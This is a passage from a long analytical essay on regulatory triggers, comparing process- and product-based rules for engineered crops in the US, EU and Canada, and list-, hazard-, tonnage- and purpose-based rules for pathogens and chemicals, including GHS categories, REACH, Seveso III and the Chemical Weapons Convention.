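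APHIS used its authority over *plant pests*, organisms that injure or cause disease in plants, to issue biotechnology regulations in 1987. The regulations apply to a "regulated article", an organism altered by genetic engineering that either contains genetic material from a plant pest or is, in the agency's judgment, likely to be a plant pest itself. A developer must get a permit, or in some cases only notify the agency, before importing a regulated article, moving it between states or planting it outdoors. To sell it freely, the developer petitions for "nonregulated status", and APHIS compares the article's plant-pest risk with that of a similar unmodified plant.

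This is nominally a test of hazard, but for the first generation of engineered crops it mainly tested which technique the engineers had used. They usually inserted genes with the help of *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, and often switched the genes on with a piece of DNA from a plant virus. Both the bacterium and the virus are plant pests, so almost any crop made in the standard way contained plant-pest DNA. These fragments could not cause disease, but they brought the crop under the rules whether its new trait was insect resistance or a different petal colour.

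The trigger still applies to some unlikely plants. In October 2026 APHIS released from regulation an African marigold that the Ball Horticultural Company engineered to have red petals, according to ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Genetically Engineered Marigold With Red Flowers* (2026). A few weeks earlier it had done the same for an American chestnut that tolerates chestnut blight (ISAAA, *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance*, 2026). The chestnut's developers, at the State University of New York, hope to restore a tree that once dominated eastern forests. The trigger applies equally to both plants, although a tree meant to spread in the wild raises much larger ecological questions than a bedding plant.

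Developers could also avoid the trigger by changing technique. In 2011 APHIS decided that these rules gave it no authority over a Kentucky bluegrass that the lawn company Scotts had engineered to survive the herbicide glyphosate. Scotts had shot the genes into the plant's cells on metal particles instead of using *Agrobacterium*, and had taken none of the DNA from plant pests. If it had used the bacterium to insert the same genes, the grass would have been a regulated article. Like the owner of the 29-centimetre pool, Scotts complied with the rule by changing something that had little to do with the hazard.

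Gene editing made such cases common, because an edited plant need not contain DNA from any other organism. In the best-known example, Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, edited a white button mushroom with the tool CRISPR, deleting a few letters of DNA in one of the genes for an enzyme that turns mushrooms brown. APHIS answered his inquiry in April 2016, saying the mushroom was not a regulated article because it contained no plant-pest DNA and the agency had no reason to think it was a pest. The decision was probably sensible for a mushroom that browns more slowly, but the reasoning about plant-pest DNA would apply equally to an edited plant with a more troublesome trait.

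Weediness is one such trait. A glyphosate-tolerant creeping bentgrass, which Scotts and Monsanto developed for golf courses, escaped from plantings in Oregon in 2003 and established itself along irrigation canals, where managers found it hard to kill. APHIS still granted it nonregulated status in 2017, because the bentgrass was a weed but did not injure other plants as a plant pest does. According to the Congressional Research Service, once APHIS finds that an organism is not a plant pest, it must grant that status and has no authority under the Plant Protection Act to keep regulating it.

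### The 2020 rule and the court

In May 2020 APHIS replaced its 1987 regulations with the SECURE rule. APHIS's *Revised Biotechnology Regulations (Previously SECURE Rule)* describes the change as a move from the method of production to the organism's properties. The rule exempted certain plants that breeders could have developed conventionally, because APHIS considered them unlikely to pose a greater plant-pest risk than conventional plants. A plant with a single edited DNA letter, such as the second canola, was exempt. Developers could decide for themselves whether a plant qualified, and could ask for written confirmation. Other plants went through a Regulatory Status Review, in which the agency looked for a plausible way that the plant could increase plant-pest risk.

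The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and edited plants would now escape oversight. The grain traders' association thought the exemptions too broad and opaque, and feared trouble with foreign buyers whose governments might still regulate the crops. The National Corn Growers Association welcomed the rule and hoped for further streamlining.

On 2 December 2024 a federal court in northern California vacated the SECURE rule, cancelling its legal effect. *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, gives two main reasons. APHIS had dismissed without sound analysis concerns that engineered plants might become weeds, though it had raised the same concerns itself during nearly 15 years of earlier reform attempts. It had also failed to analyse conflicting scientific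 evidence about the exemption for plants that conventional breeding could produce.

The court decided the case on how APHIS had justified its rule, and did not hold that an agency must regulate by technique. But its second ground concerns an argument central to most product-based reforms, that breeders could have made the same plant anyway. That is a claim about what is possible, and it implies lower risk only if conventionally bred plants are safe and the edited plant resembles them. An agency that relies on this claim needs evidence for both conditions.

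The old rules then came back. APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* confirms that decisions and permits issued before the judgment remain valid, so two similar plants may now differ in legal status because one developer wrote to the agency earlier. APHIS reopened its inquiry and permit processes in January 2025, notifications in February and petitions in March. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the agency was still handling new petitions under the old rules in November 2026, including one for an engineered corn.

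APHIS is working on a narrower replacement for the SECURE rule and sent an interim final rule to the White House for review in June 2026. According to the official description quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026), the rule would exempt plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates and products that APHIS has already reviewed and released, and would relax permits for some common laboratory organisms. These changes would remove duplicate reviews but leave the plant-pest trigger in place. The Breakthrough Institute's *SECURE Rule Vacature Creates Opportunity for USDA* argues that the agency should go further and use the judgment as an opportunity to write rules properly based on products and their risks.

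### Europe's long safety record

EU law started from the opposite principle, regulating organisms by how they were made. Directive 2001/18, the EU's main law on releasing GMOs into the environment, defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Developers need a risk assessment and then authorisation before growing or selling one. Taken literally, the definition also covers mutagenesis, the deliberate causing of mutations, which breeders have used to produce many ordinary crop varieties. An annex therefore exempts mutagenesis. The reason, given in a recital, is that some techniques have been used for many purposes and have a "long safety record".

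It was unclear whether the exemption covered gene editing, which is a form of mutagenesis but hardly existed in 2001. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight other groups challenged France's exemption of plants made herbicide-tolerant by mutagenesis, and the French court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. On 25 July 2018, in Case C-528/16, the Court held that all organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs, and that the exemption covers only techniques with a long record of safe use. Techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 fell under the full rules. The Court reasoned that their risks might be similar to those of transgenic methods, and that exempting them would defeat the Directive's precautionary purpose.

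The ruling made a plant's legal status depend on the history of the technique used to make it. Two canola plants with the same one-letter change in their DNA could be regulated differently because a chemical had made the change in one and an editing tool had made it in the other. The Court's reasoning is easier to defend as a rule about evidence than as a rule about danger. Decades of growing crops from mutation breeding had given regulators some reason for confidence, and in 2018 they had no such record for edited crops. But a technique cannot build up a record in Europe while the rules discourage anyone from using it there.

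Enforcement was the other problem. An inspector can usually detect a transgene because the plant would not otherwise contain it. But the EU's network of GMO laboratories concluded in 2023 that when an edited product has the same DNA sequence as one produced by nature or conventional breeding, no analytical method can distinguish them. Inspectors must then rely on the developer's records, as with the two credit scorecards that ended in the same formula.

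Even those records may not establish how an organism was made. The American company Cibus used an early form of gene editing while developing a herbicide-tolerant canola, but Canadian regulatory documents attribute the mutation behind the tolerance to chance during cell culture. The mutation's origin made no difference in Canada, where the trait required an assessment either way, but in the EU it could determine whether the canola is subject to GMO law.

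### The EU's criteria of equivalence

The EU has now partly changed its approach. Its *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on 17 June 2026, covers plants made with two kinds of technique. *Targeted mutagenesis* changes DNA at chosen places. *Cisgenesis* inserts genetic material from the plant's own species or a relative that breeders could cross it with. The regulation divides these new genomic technique (NGT) plants into two categories. Category 1 plants are equivalent to conventional ones and are exempt from the GMO rules. All the others are in category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

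The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. The European Commission confirms that edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules until then.

An annex sets out the criteria of equivalence. For targeted mutagenesis, each change must be one of the following:

- a substitution or insertion of no more than 20 nucleotides (letters of DNA)
- a deletion of any length

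Any one protein-coding sequence may contain no more than three of these changes. Changes in regulatory sequences, which control when a gene is active, do not count towards this limit. For cisgenesis, the developer may insert or swap in unbroken sequences from the breeders' gene pool, or invert or move the plant's own sequences. The result generally must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless it reproduces a combination already found in that gene pool.

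A plant may have up to 20 modifications for each copy of its basic chromosome set. The limit is therefore 40 for a species with two copies and 80 for a cultivated potato, which has four. A potato breeder who disables all four copies of a gene with one small deletion in each uses 4 of the 80.

These tests use exact counts, so they are much easier to apply than a standard such as "low risk". But they measure how much a plant's DNA has changed, which is only a proxy for what the plant can do. The one-letter change that made the second canola survive a herbicide passes the size limit, while a 21-letter insertion in an inactive stretch of DNA fails it, even though the insertion may do nothing.

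The drafters dealt with the most obvious mismatch by adding a test based on traits. A plant cannot be in category 1 if its developer intended it to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. The second canola therefore goes into category 2, even though only one letter of its DNA was changed. A recital explains that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". That is a good reason to regulate all three canolas, but the regulation applies it only to plants from the new techniques, so the canola from mutation breeding stays exempt.

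The European Parliament presented the reform as a shift towards regulating plants by "what they finally look like genetically and not how they were made", according to a press release reproduced in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. This is about half right, because the criteria concern the finished plant but apply only to plants made with certain techniques. Mutation breeding, for example, can cause far more than 20 changes per chromosome set, but breeders are not required to count them.

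Technique also matters after approval. Conventionally bred offspring of category 1 plants stay in category 1 without a new check, even if a cross combines the edits of both parents. A breeder could therefore use crossing to produce a plant with more edits than would be allowed in a plant edited directly.

The regulation covers only plants and certain algae. Yang's mushroom is a fungus, so in the EU it would remain under the full GMO rules after 2028. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the lack of any route for edited farm animals and microorganisms among the reform's remaining limits. The drafters left these organisms out because scientists know less about them. That may justify more caution, but a mushroom with a small deletion is a weak example of the danger.

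The EU has not yet settled how developers must show that a plant meets the criteria. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules a further legal act on this for adoption in early 2028, and the European Food Safety Authority will finish its guidance only after that. Breeding a new variety takes many years, so companies are already choosing projects without knowing exactly what proof they will need. The Commission may also amend the criteria if it publishes scientific evidence that they no longer reflect what nature or conventional breeding can produce.

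### Canada's plants with novel traits

Canada has come closest to a pure product trigger. Under Part V of its Seeds Regulations, a developer must notify the Canadian Food Inspection Agency and obtain an authorisation before releasing a *plant with a novel trait*. A trait is novel if it is new to cultivated populations of that species in Canada, or well outside their normal range, and could affect the environment. The rule applies regardless of the technique used, so Canadian regulators have assessed herbicide-tolerant canola, wheat and lentils produced by mutation breeding, none of which would have come under the American or European rules for modified organisms.

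This trigger tracks the hazard of herbicide tolerance much better than the others. It also covers conventional breeders, who in most countries never deal with a biotechnology regulator, and they have to predict whether the agency will consider their plant novel. That is easy when a trait is entirely new to a crop, but much harder when the trait varies by degree, as oil content, drought tolerance and height do. Stuart Smyth, an agricultural economist at the University of Saskatchewan, has described a rule of thumb under which a trait may count as novel when it differs by 20 to 30 percent from existing varieties. But breeders aim to push traits beyond the current range. Under this rule, a breeder who improves drought tolerance by 15 percent can go straight to market, while one who improves it by 35 percent may first need an environmental assessment, even though the second plant is not obviously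 more dangerous.

Smyth, Gleim and Lubieniechi (2020) surveyed Canadian plant breeders for *Regulatory Barriers to Innovative Plant Breeding in Canada* and found that many saw the novelty rules as an obstacle to their work. This is evidence that the rules burden breeders, but a survey of the people under a rule is likely to capture its burdens better than its benefits, and it cannot show how many harmful plants the rules kept out of fields.

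The agency tried to reduce the uncertainty with new guidance in 2023. Most edited plants that contain no DNA from another species no longer need an assessment, with exceptions for traits that could cause harm, such as herbicide tolerance. Developers can now tell more easily whether a plant needs an assessment. But Canada now uses foreign DNA as a convenient sign that a plant needs attention, which brings its system a little closer to a process test.

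### Approval times and costs

Comparisons of approval times in the EU and the United States do not show which kind of trigger is less burdensome. *Trends in Approval Times for Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States and the European Union* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) reports that crops took an average of 1,763 days, or nearly five years, to pass through the EU system from 1996 to 2015. In the United States, the average was 1,321 days from 1988 to 1997 and 2,467 days, or almost seven years, from 1998 to 2015.

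These figures do not show that the European system was faster. The American count begins with field trials, so it includes years in which the company was still developing its product, whereas the European count begins with an application, and most EU applications were to import a crop, not to grow it. Because nearly all the crops in both groups were transgenic, and both systems covered transgenic crops, the study measures how long it took to meet the obligations once a trigger had applied. It provides little evidence about the triggers themselves.

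According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Agriculture reported that certain reviews under the SECURE rule took about 41 days on average, and that small and medium-sized firms made up a substantial share of applicants. That is much shorter than several years, but many of these developers were asking about plants with modest changes, so the average does not show that harder cases would go as quickly.

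In a study for the industry association CropLife International, the consultancy AgbioInvestor (2022) estimated that bringing a new transgenic trait to market cost about $115 million, with regulation accounting for more than a third. The estimate is based on a few large companies selling in many countries, so the total can't be attributed to any single government's trigger. It helps explain why so many engineered crops are versions of corn, soybean and cotton. A new marigold or lettuce rarely earns enough to cover that cost, and whether the trigger applies may matter more to a small breeder than the obligations themselves.

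### The case for process triggers

There are good arguments for process triggers, though scientists often dismiss them as irrational. A developer always knows which technique it used, so it can tell at the start of a project whether the law will apply, while a Canadian breeder may have to grow the plant before asking. Process triggers also make sense when nobody yet knows what could go wrong. A new technique might have effects that nobody has thought to look for, and a product test could miss them because it covers only traits that someone has anticipated. Regulating everything made with the technique, at least for a while, gives regulators a chance to discover such effects.

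Critics of process-based rules reply that technique is a poor guide to which plants are dangerous. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe than others. It concluded that new methods had blurred the line between engineering and conventional breeding so much that process-based rules were hard to defend, and it recommended testing new varieties according to their novelty and potential hazard. Rules that apply only to engineered crops would also miss hazards from conventional breeding, such as the Lenape potato, which American breeders released in the 1960s and withdrew a few years later because it contained too much of a natural toxin.

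This reply is strong against a permanent process trigger but weaker against a temporary one. In 2000 regulators could reasonably have treated "transgenic" as a sign of uncertainty. But such rules usually outlast the uncertainty. The 1987 American regulations are back in force in 2026, and the EU took eight years after the Court's ruling to adopt a different rule for edited plants.

Consumer choice is a separate argument for regulating organisms by how they were made, and evidence about safety does not answer it. Some people object to genetic engineering itself, as others object to eating meat, and they cannot act on that objection unless they know how their food was produced. A trait-based rule does not give them that information. Organic farmers have built a market on differences in how food is produced.

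A law can meet this concern by using different triggers for different obligations. The EU's new regulation partly does this. Category 1 plants skip the safety assessment for GMOs, but they go into a public database, sellers must label their seed, and organic farmers may not use them. Food from these plants, however, can be sold to shoppers without a GMO label. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement, made on the day of the vote, that accused Parliament of failing to protect consumers, farmers and breeders. The regulation's supporters can answer that a label nobody can check in a laboratory invites fraud. But sellers of organic and fair-trade food already rely on audited records instead of laboratory tests, so this answer shows only that labelling would cost money.

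### Dangerous pathogens: lists and functions

Regulators of dangerous microbes face a related choice, usually between naming organisms and describing what they can do. In the United States, laboratories that hold a *select agent*, one of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, must register with the government, undergo inspections and have their staff vetted. Chemical regulators also use such lists. Like other simple triggers, lists are easy to apply, because a laboratory manager can check the freezer inventory against one and get a definite answer.

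A list can include only pathogens that are already known. The American list did not include the virus behind the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, until 2012. A newly discovered pathogen is unlisted at first, however dangerous it is, and so is a modified version of an unlisted one. A list can also cover too much, because a weakened strain for vaccine research may keep the name of its dangerous parent. The American programme therefore excludes particular weakened strains one at a time.

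The alternative is to define the agents by function. A 2024 US policy on high-risk research defined pathogens that could cause a pandemic by their likely ability to spread widely among people and cause serious disease. Such a definition covers organisms that no one has yet discovered or made. But a researcher has to predict how an organism will behave before doing the experiment, and two competent reviewers may disagree. In May 2025, the month the policy took effect, a presidential order called for a replacement.

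Some experts have hoped to predict an organism's abilities from its DNA, so that a rule could be as certain as a list and as broad as a functional definition. In *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that scientists could not reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous. How harmful a microbe is depends on many genes acting together and on the host it infects. The committee thought that sequences could still help to decide whether a new organism belongs with a listed one, which would make the edges of the list clearer but not replace it.

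The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 regulates by purpose rather than by how an organism was made or what it is. It prohibits developing or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Because this wording names no pathogens, it covers any new one. However, the treaty provides no inspectors, and an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory intends to do with a culture that could serve equally well for a vaccine or a weapon.

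## Chemicals: toxicity, quantity and use

Governments regulate chemicals through several laws with different triggers, so one substance can come under many of them. In the European Union, a cylinder of chlorine must carry a warning label because the gas is toxic. A company that makes chlorine must register it if it makes more than a set tonnage each year, and a waterworks that stores enough of it must plan for a major accident. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon but allows its use to disinfect drinking water.

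### Toxicity in a standard test

The United Nations first published the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) in 2003 as a set of criteria for governments to copy into their own laws. The system classifies substances by intrinsic hazard, mostly using test results. *Assigning hazard categories*, by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), lists ten kinds of health hazard in the system, including skin corrosion, cancer and harm to reproduction. Other criteria cover physical dangers such as explosion, and damage to the environment.

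*Acute toxicity* means serious harm, such as death, after a single or brief exposure. Toxicologists usually express it as the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In one standard method, described in the OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022), a laboratory gives one animal a dose and waits, usually for two days. If the animal survives, the next one gets about three times as much, and if it dies, the next one gets about a third as much. The doses soon fluctuate around the lethal level, and the laboratory uses a statistical formula to estimate the LD50 from the sequence of deaths and survivals.

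The GHS then sorts substances by fixed cut-offs. The compliance site Certifico reproduces the UN's table, which has five categories for poisons taken by mouth. The EU's version, in reachonline.eu's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic*, has only the first four.

| Category | Lethal dose by mouth (mg per kg of body weight) | Warning on an EU label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Fatal if swallowed |
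| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | None, because the EU does not use this category |

Table salt has an LD50 of about 3,000 mg/kg in rats, which puts it in category 5 under the UN's Globally Harmonized System (GHS) but in no category in the EU. Both results are legitimate because the GHS lets each government choose which categories to adopt, so governments can share a measurement and still have different triggers for regulation.

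Companies can calculate the category of a mixture without testing it on animals. If C is the percentage of each toxic ingredient and T is its lethal dose, the lethal dose of the mixture comes from this formula:

100 / T(mixture) = C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + …

Suppose a cleaning product contains 10 percent of a substance with a lethal dose of 100, and the rest is harmless. The right-hand side is 10/100, or 0.1, so the mixture's lethal dose is 1,000. This puts the product in category 4, although the pure substance is in category 3.

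A law that regulates substances by their toxicity test results comes about as close as any law does to regulating by hazard itself. The result does not depend on who makes the substance or how, and two competent laboratories should roughly agree on it. But a test detects only the kind of harm it is designed to measure. Asbestos would do well in a test of acute toxicity because the cancers it causes take decades to develop.

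The GHS classifies carcinogens by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, rather than by their potency. Category 1A contains substances known to cause cancer in people, category 1B those presumed to do so, largely from animal studies, and category 2 those suspected of doing so. A weak carcinogen that scientists have studied for fifty years can therefore end up in a higher category than a potent one that hardly anyone has studied.

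### Hazard cut-offs and unreasonable risk

EU pesticide law uses some of these categories to ban ingredients. Under Regulation 1107/2009, the EU cannot normally approve an active ingredient that is a category 1A or 1B mutagen (a substance that damages genes). It also cannot normally approve carcinogens or reproductive toxins in those categories unless people's exposure is negligible, for example because farmers use the substance only in closed systems. A narrow exception allows some of these ingredients for up to five years if nothing else can control a serious danger to crops. Lawyers call these rules *hazard cut-offs* because they apply before anyone estimates how much of the substance people will breathe or eat. An ingredient that the cut-offs don't exclude still has to pass a risk assessment.

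American law regulates chemicals by risk from the start. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may register a pesticide only if it will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which the statute defines by weighing the risks against the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the product. Residues on food have to meet a stricter standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm. For most industrial chemicals, the test under the Toxic Substances Control Act is whether they pose an "unreasonable risk". Since 2016 the EPA has had to decide this without considering costs, though it still considers them when choosing a remedy.

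The fungicide mancozeb fared differently under the two systems. The EU refused to renew its approval in 2020, partly because it was classified as a category 1B reproductive toxin. The EPA continued to allow it, with conditions to protect workers. The case doesn't cleanly separate hazard from risk, however, because European assessors had also estimated that some people would be exposed above the safe level.

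Supporters of cut-offs distrust exposure estimates, with some reason. An estimate may assume that every farm worker wears gloves and that every sprayer works properly. Risk tests can also require more proof than an agency can supply. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989. In 1991 a federal appeals court accepted that asbestos was dangerous but struck down most of the ban, mainly because the agency had not shown that gentler measures would fail. The EPA did not ban chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported, until 2024, after Congress had rewritten the statute.

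The case against hazard cut-offs is that they ignore dose. Alcohol is a proven cause of cancer, so a strict cut-off for drinks would ban even an occasional glass of wine. A ban can also push farmers towards a pesticide ingredient that passes the cut-off but does more harm in the amounts they use. Cut-offs seem easier to defend the harder it is for officials to predict, control or measure exposure.

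#### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 a joint meeting of experts from the WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. Newspapers reported that the WHO had contradicted itself.

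IARC and the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues answered different questions about glyphosate. IARC identifies hazards, meaning substances that can cause cancer at some level of exposure, without estimating how likely that is at everyday levels. It puts glyphosate in its "probably carcinogenic" group, which also contains red meat and night-shift work. The joint meeting assessed the risk from the residues that people eat. Glyphosate could cause cancer in someone who sprays it every day for years and still be harmless in the amounts left on breakfast cereal.

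The difference between hazard and risk explains only part of the dispute, although it is often presented as the full explanation. In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic *hazard*, the same question IARC had considered. IARC relied on publicly available studies, including research on commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients. The European assessors concentrated on glyphosate alone and also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. The two bodies also disagreed about how to interpret tumours in mice.

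The legal consequences depended on which finding a law relied on. IARC's classification has no direct effect in EU pesticide law, which uses the EU's own version of the GHS categories. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, so the cut-off never applied. In 2023 the EU renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years. If ECHA had put glyphosate in category 1B, a ban would have been hard to avoid.

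California bases its list of carcinogens partly on IARC's findings. The state listed glyphosate in 2017, which would have required cancer warnings on products. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that California could not force companies to print the warning, because most regulators disagreed with it. Using another body's hazard list saves the state from repeating the science, but that body may have been answering a different question from the one the state's law is about.

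### Tonnes made and tonnes stored

A chemical's toxicity does not depend on its quantity, so toxicity alone cannot show how many people the chemical could reach. Some laws therefore base their requirements on tonnage. The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), requires a company to register any substance that it makes or imports in amounts of at least one tonne a year. The company must gather more information about the substance as that amount increases.

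| Tonnes a year, per company | Examples of what REACH can require |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Acute toxicity by mouth, effects on water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day toxicity study and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day toxicity study and a study of harm to unborn young |
| 1,000 or more | A longer study of reproduction, and sometimes a cancer study |

Each row adds to the ones above it. Volume is a proxy for exposure, on the theory that a substance made by the thousand tonnes will end up in more rivers and more people. Auditors can check volume from invoices. But tonnage, like the training compute that some AI laws count, has no direct connection with how dangerous something is. A company that imports 900 kilograms of a potent poison a year does not have to register it. Because each company's imports are counted separately, ten such companies could import nine tonnes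 a year without registering any of it.

The tonnage bands also determine how much regulators know about a substance. The most informative tests are required only from 100 or 1,000 tonnes, so regulators have the least evidence about substances that companies make in small amounts, including new ones. A low-volume chemical may look safe only because nobody has had to run those tests.

#### The Seveso addition rule

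In July 1976 an accident at a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud containing dioxin, an extremely toxic by-product. The EU's laws on major chemical accidents are named after the town. The current one, Seveso III, is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). It applies to sites based on both hazard and quantity.

An annex sets two thresholds, in tonnes, for each hazard category. A site that reaches the lower threshold is a *lower-tier* establishment, and its operator must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. A site that reaches the higher threshold is *upper-tier*, and its operator must also produce a detailed safety report and an emergency plan. For substances in GHS category 1 for acute toxicity, the thresholds are 5 and 20 tonnes. For category 2 they are ten times as high, at 50 and 200 tonnes,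 although both categories carry the same warning on an EU label, "fatal if swallowed".

The annex also names some substances and gives them their own thresholds, which override those for the category. Chlorine would have thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes under its toxicity class, but the list sets them at 10 and 25. Ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, has four pairs of thresholds for different grades and conditions. The lower-tier threshold is 5,000 tonnes for some fertiliser mixtures and 10 tonnes for material that fails to meet its specification. These entries reflect properties that a toxicity class leaves out, such as how far a gas drifts or how readily a powder detonates.

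Many sites hold several substances, each below its own threshold. The addition rule deals with them. The operator divides the quantity of each substance (q) by that substance's threshold (Q) and adds up the results:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

The directive covers the site if the total is 1 or more. The operator calculates separate totals for health, physical and environmental hazards, so a poison counts towards the physical total only if it can also burn or explode.

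A site might hold 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia, a refrigerant. Both are toxic to breathe, so they count together in the sum for health hazards.

| | Chlorine | Ammonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount on site (tonnes) | 6 | 30 | |
| Lower-tier threshold (tonnes) | 10 | 50 | |
| Amount divided by lower-tier threshold | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Upper-tier threshold (tonnes) | 25 | 200 | |
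| Amount divided by upper-tier threshold | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

The site is below both lower-tier thresholds, but its lower-tier total of 1.2 makes it a lower-tier establishment. Its upper-tier total is 0.39, well short of the level for that tier. The US rule for mixtures of radioactive materials works the same way.

An operator can get below the threshold by cutting its stock of chlorine to 3 tonnes, which brings the total down to 0.9. This is a much better form of avoidance than building a pool 29 centimetres deep, because it leaves less chlorine to leak. Moving half the chlorine to another tank on the site would not lower the total, because the directive defines an establishment as the whole location under one operator's control. But a site that keeps less in stock may need more deliveries, and this may move some of the hazard onto the roads, where the directive does not cover lorries.

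The sum does not depend on a site's surroundings or on how an accident might happen. A tank beside a school counts the same as one on a remote headland, and chlorine and ammonia are added together even if no single accident could release both. Exposure matters later, when the operator of an upper-tier site works through accident scenarios for its safety report and when planners decide what people may build nearby. As with the tritium threshold for fusion plants, a quick check of quantities determines which sites need the slower study.

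Because the annex uses GHS-style categories, its scope changes automatically when scientists reclassify a substance. The Council of the EU noted in a 2010 document on the draft that this might bring in substances that could not cause a major accident or exclude some that could. The Commission wanted the power to correct such mismatches itself, but the final directive gives it less freedom and requires it to propose new legislation to remove a substance. The link to the categories keeps the law up to date without amendment, but it also means that a toxicologist's labelling decision can bring a warehouse under the major-accident rules.

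### The purpose of a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to cover poisons that also have ordinary uses. Under Article II, as published by India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Diplomats call this rule the *general purpose criterion*. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and domestic law enforcement.

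The same chemical can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its intended use. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's lists, but using it as a weapon is still a violation.

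The treaty's three *schedules* of named chemicals determine what states must declare and what inspectors may routinely check. Schedule 1 contains substances with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals with large industrial uses, such as phosgene, which companies use to make plastics. States must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one of these chemicals in a year. According to NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, the considerations for listing a chemical in Schedule 3 include past use as a weapon, lethality and production in large commercial quantities. Chlorine seems to meet all of these, but it is so common that inspectors would learn very little from routine declarations.

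The general purpose criterion prevents a government from escaping the treaty by inventing a new poison. A government could do that if the schedules were a list of banned chemicals, as people often assume. Like the purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention, the criterion is hard to enforce on its own, and the schedules give inspectors specific chemicals whose quantities they can check.

The Novichok nerve agents show how the two parts work together. Soviet chemists developed them during the Cold War, and none was on the schedules in March 2018, when one poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. The general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use the agent as a weapon. But because the agent was unlisted, states did not have to declare stocks of it, and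 the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply.

In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first time they had changed the schedules. They adopted two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia, and the additions took effect in June 2020. Some of the new entries cover whole families of chemicals that share a skeleton but have different groups of atoms attached, so a small change to the molecule does not take it off the list. However, publishing a formula for a family may also help would-be poisoners identify chemicals to investigate.

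Even the listed families left a gap. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found that his blood and urine contained a nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones. It was not on the schedules, but the general purpose criterion still covered it.

### Replacing one chemical with its relative

Manufacturers can also get around a list of restricted chemicals without meaning any harm. When a regulator restricts a chemical, the easiest replacement is often a closely related one that does the same job, and it may well do the same damage. Chemists call this *regrettable substitution*.

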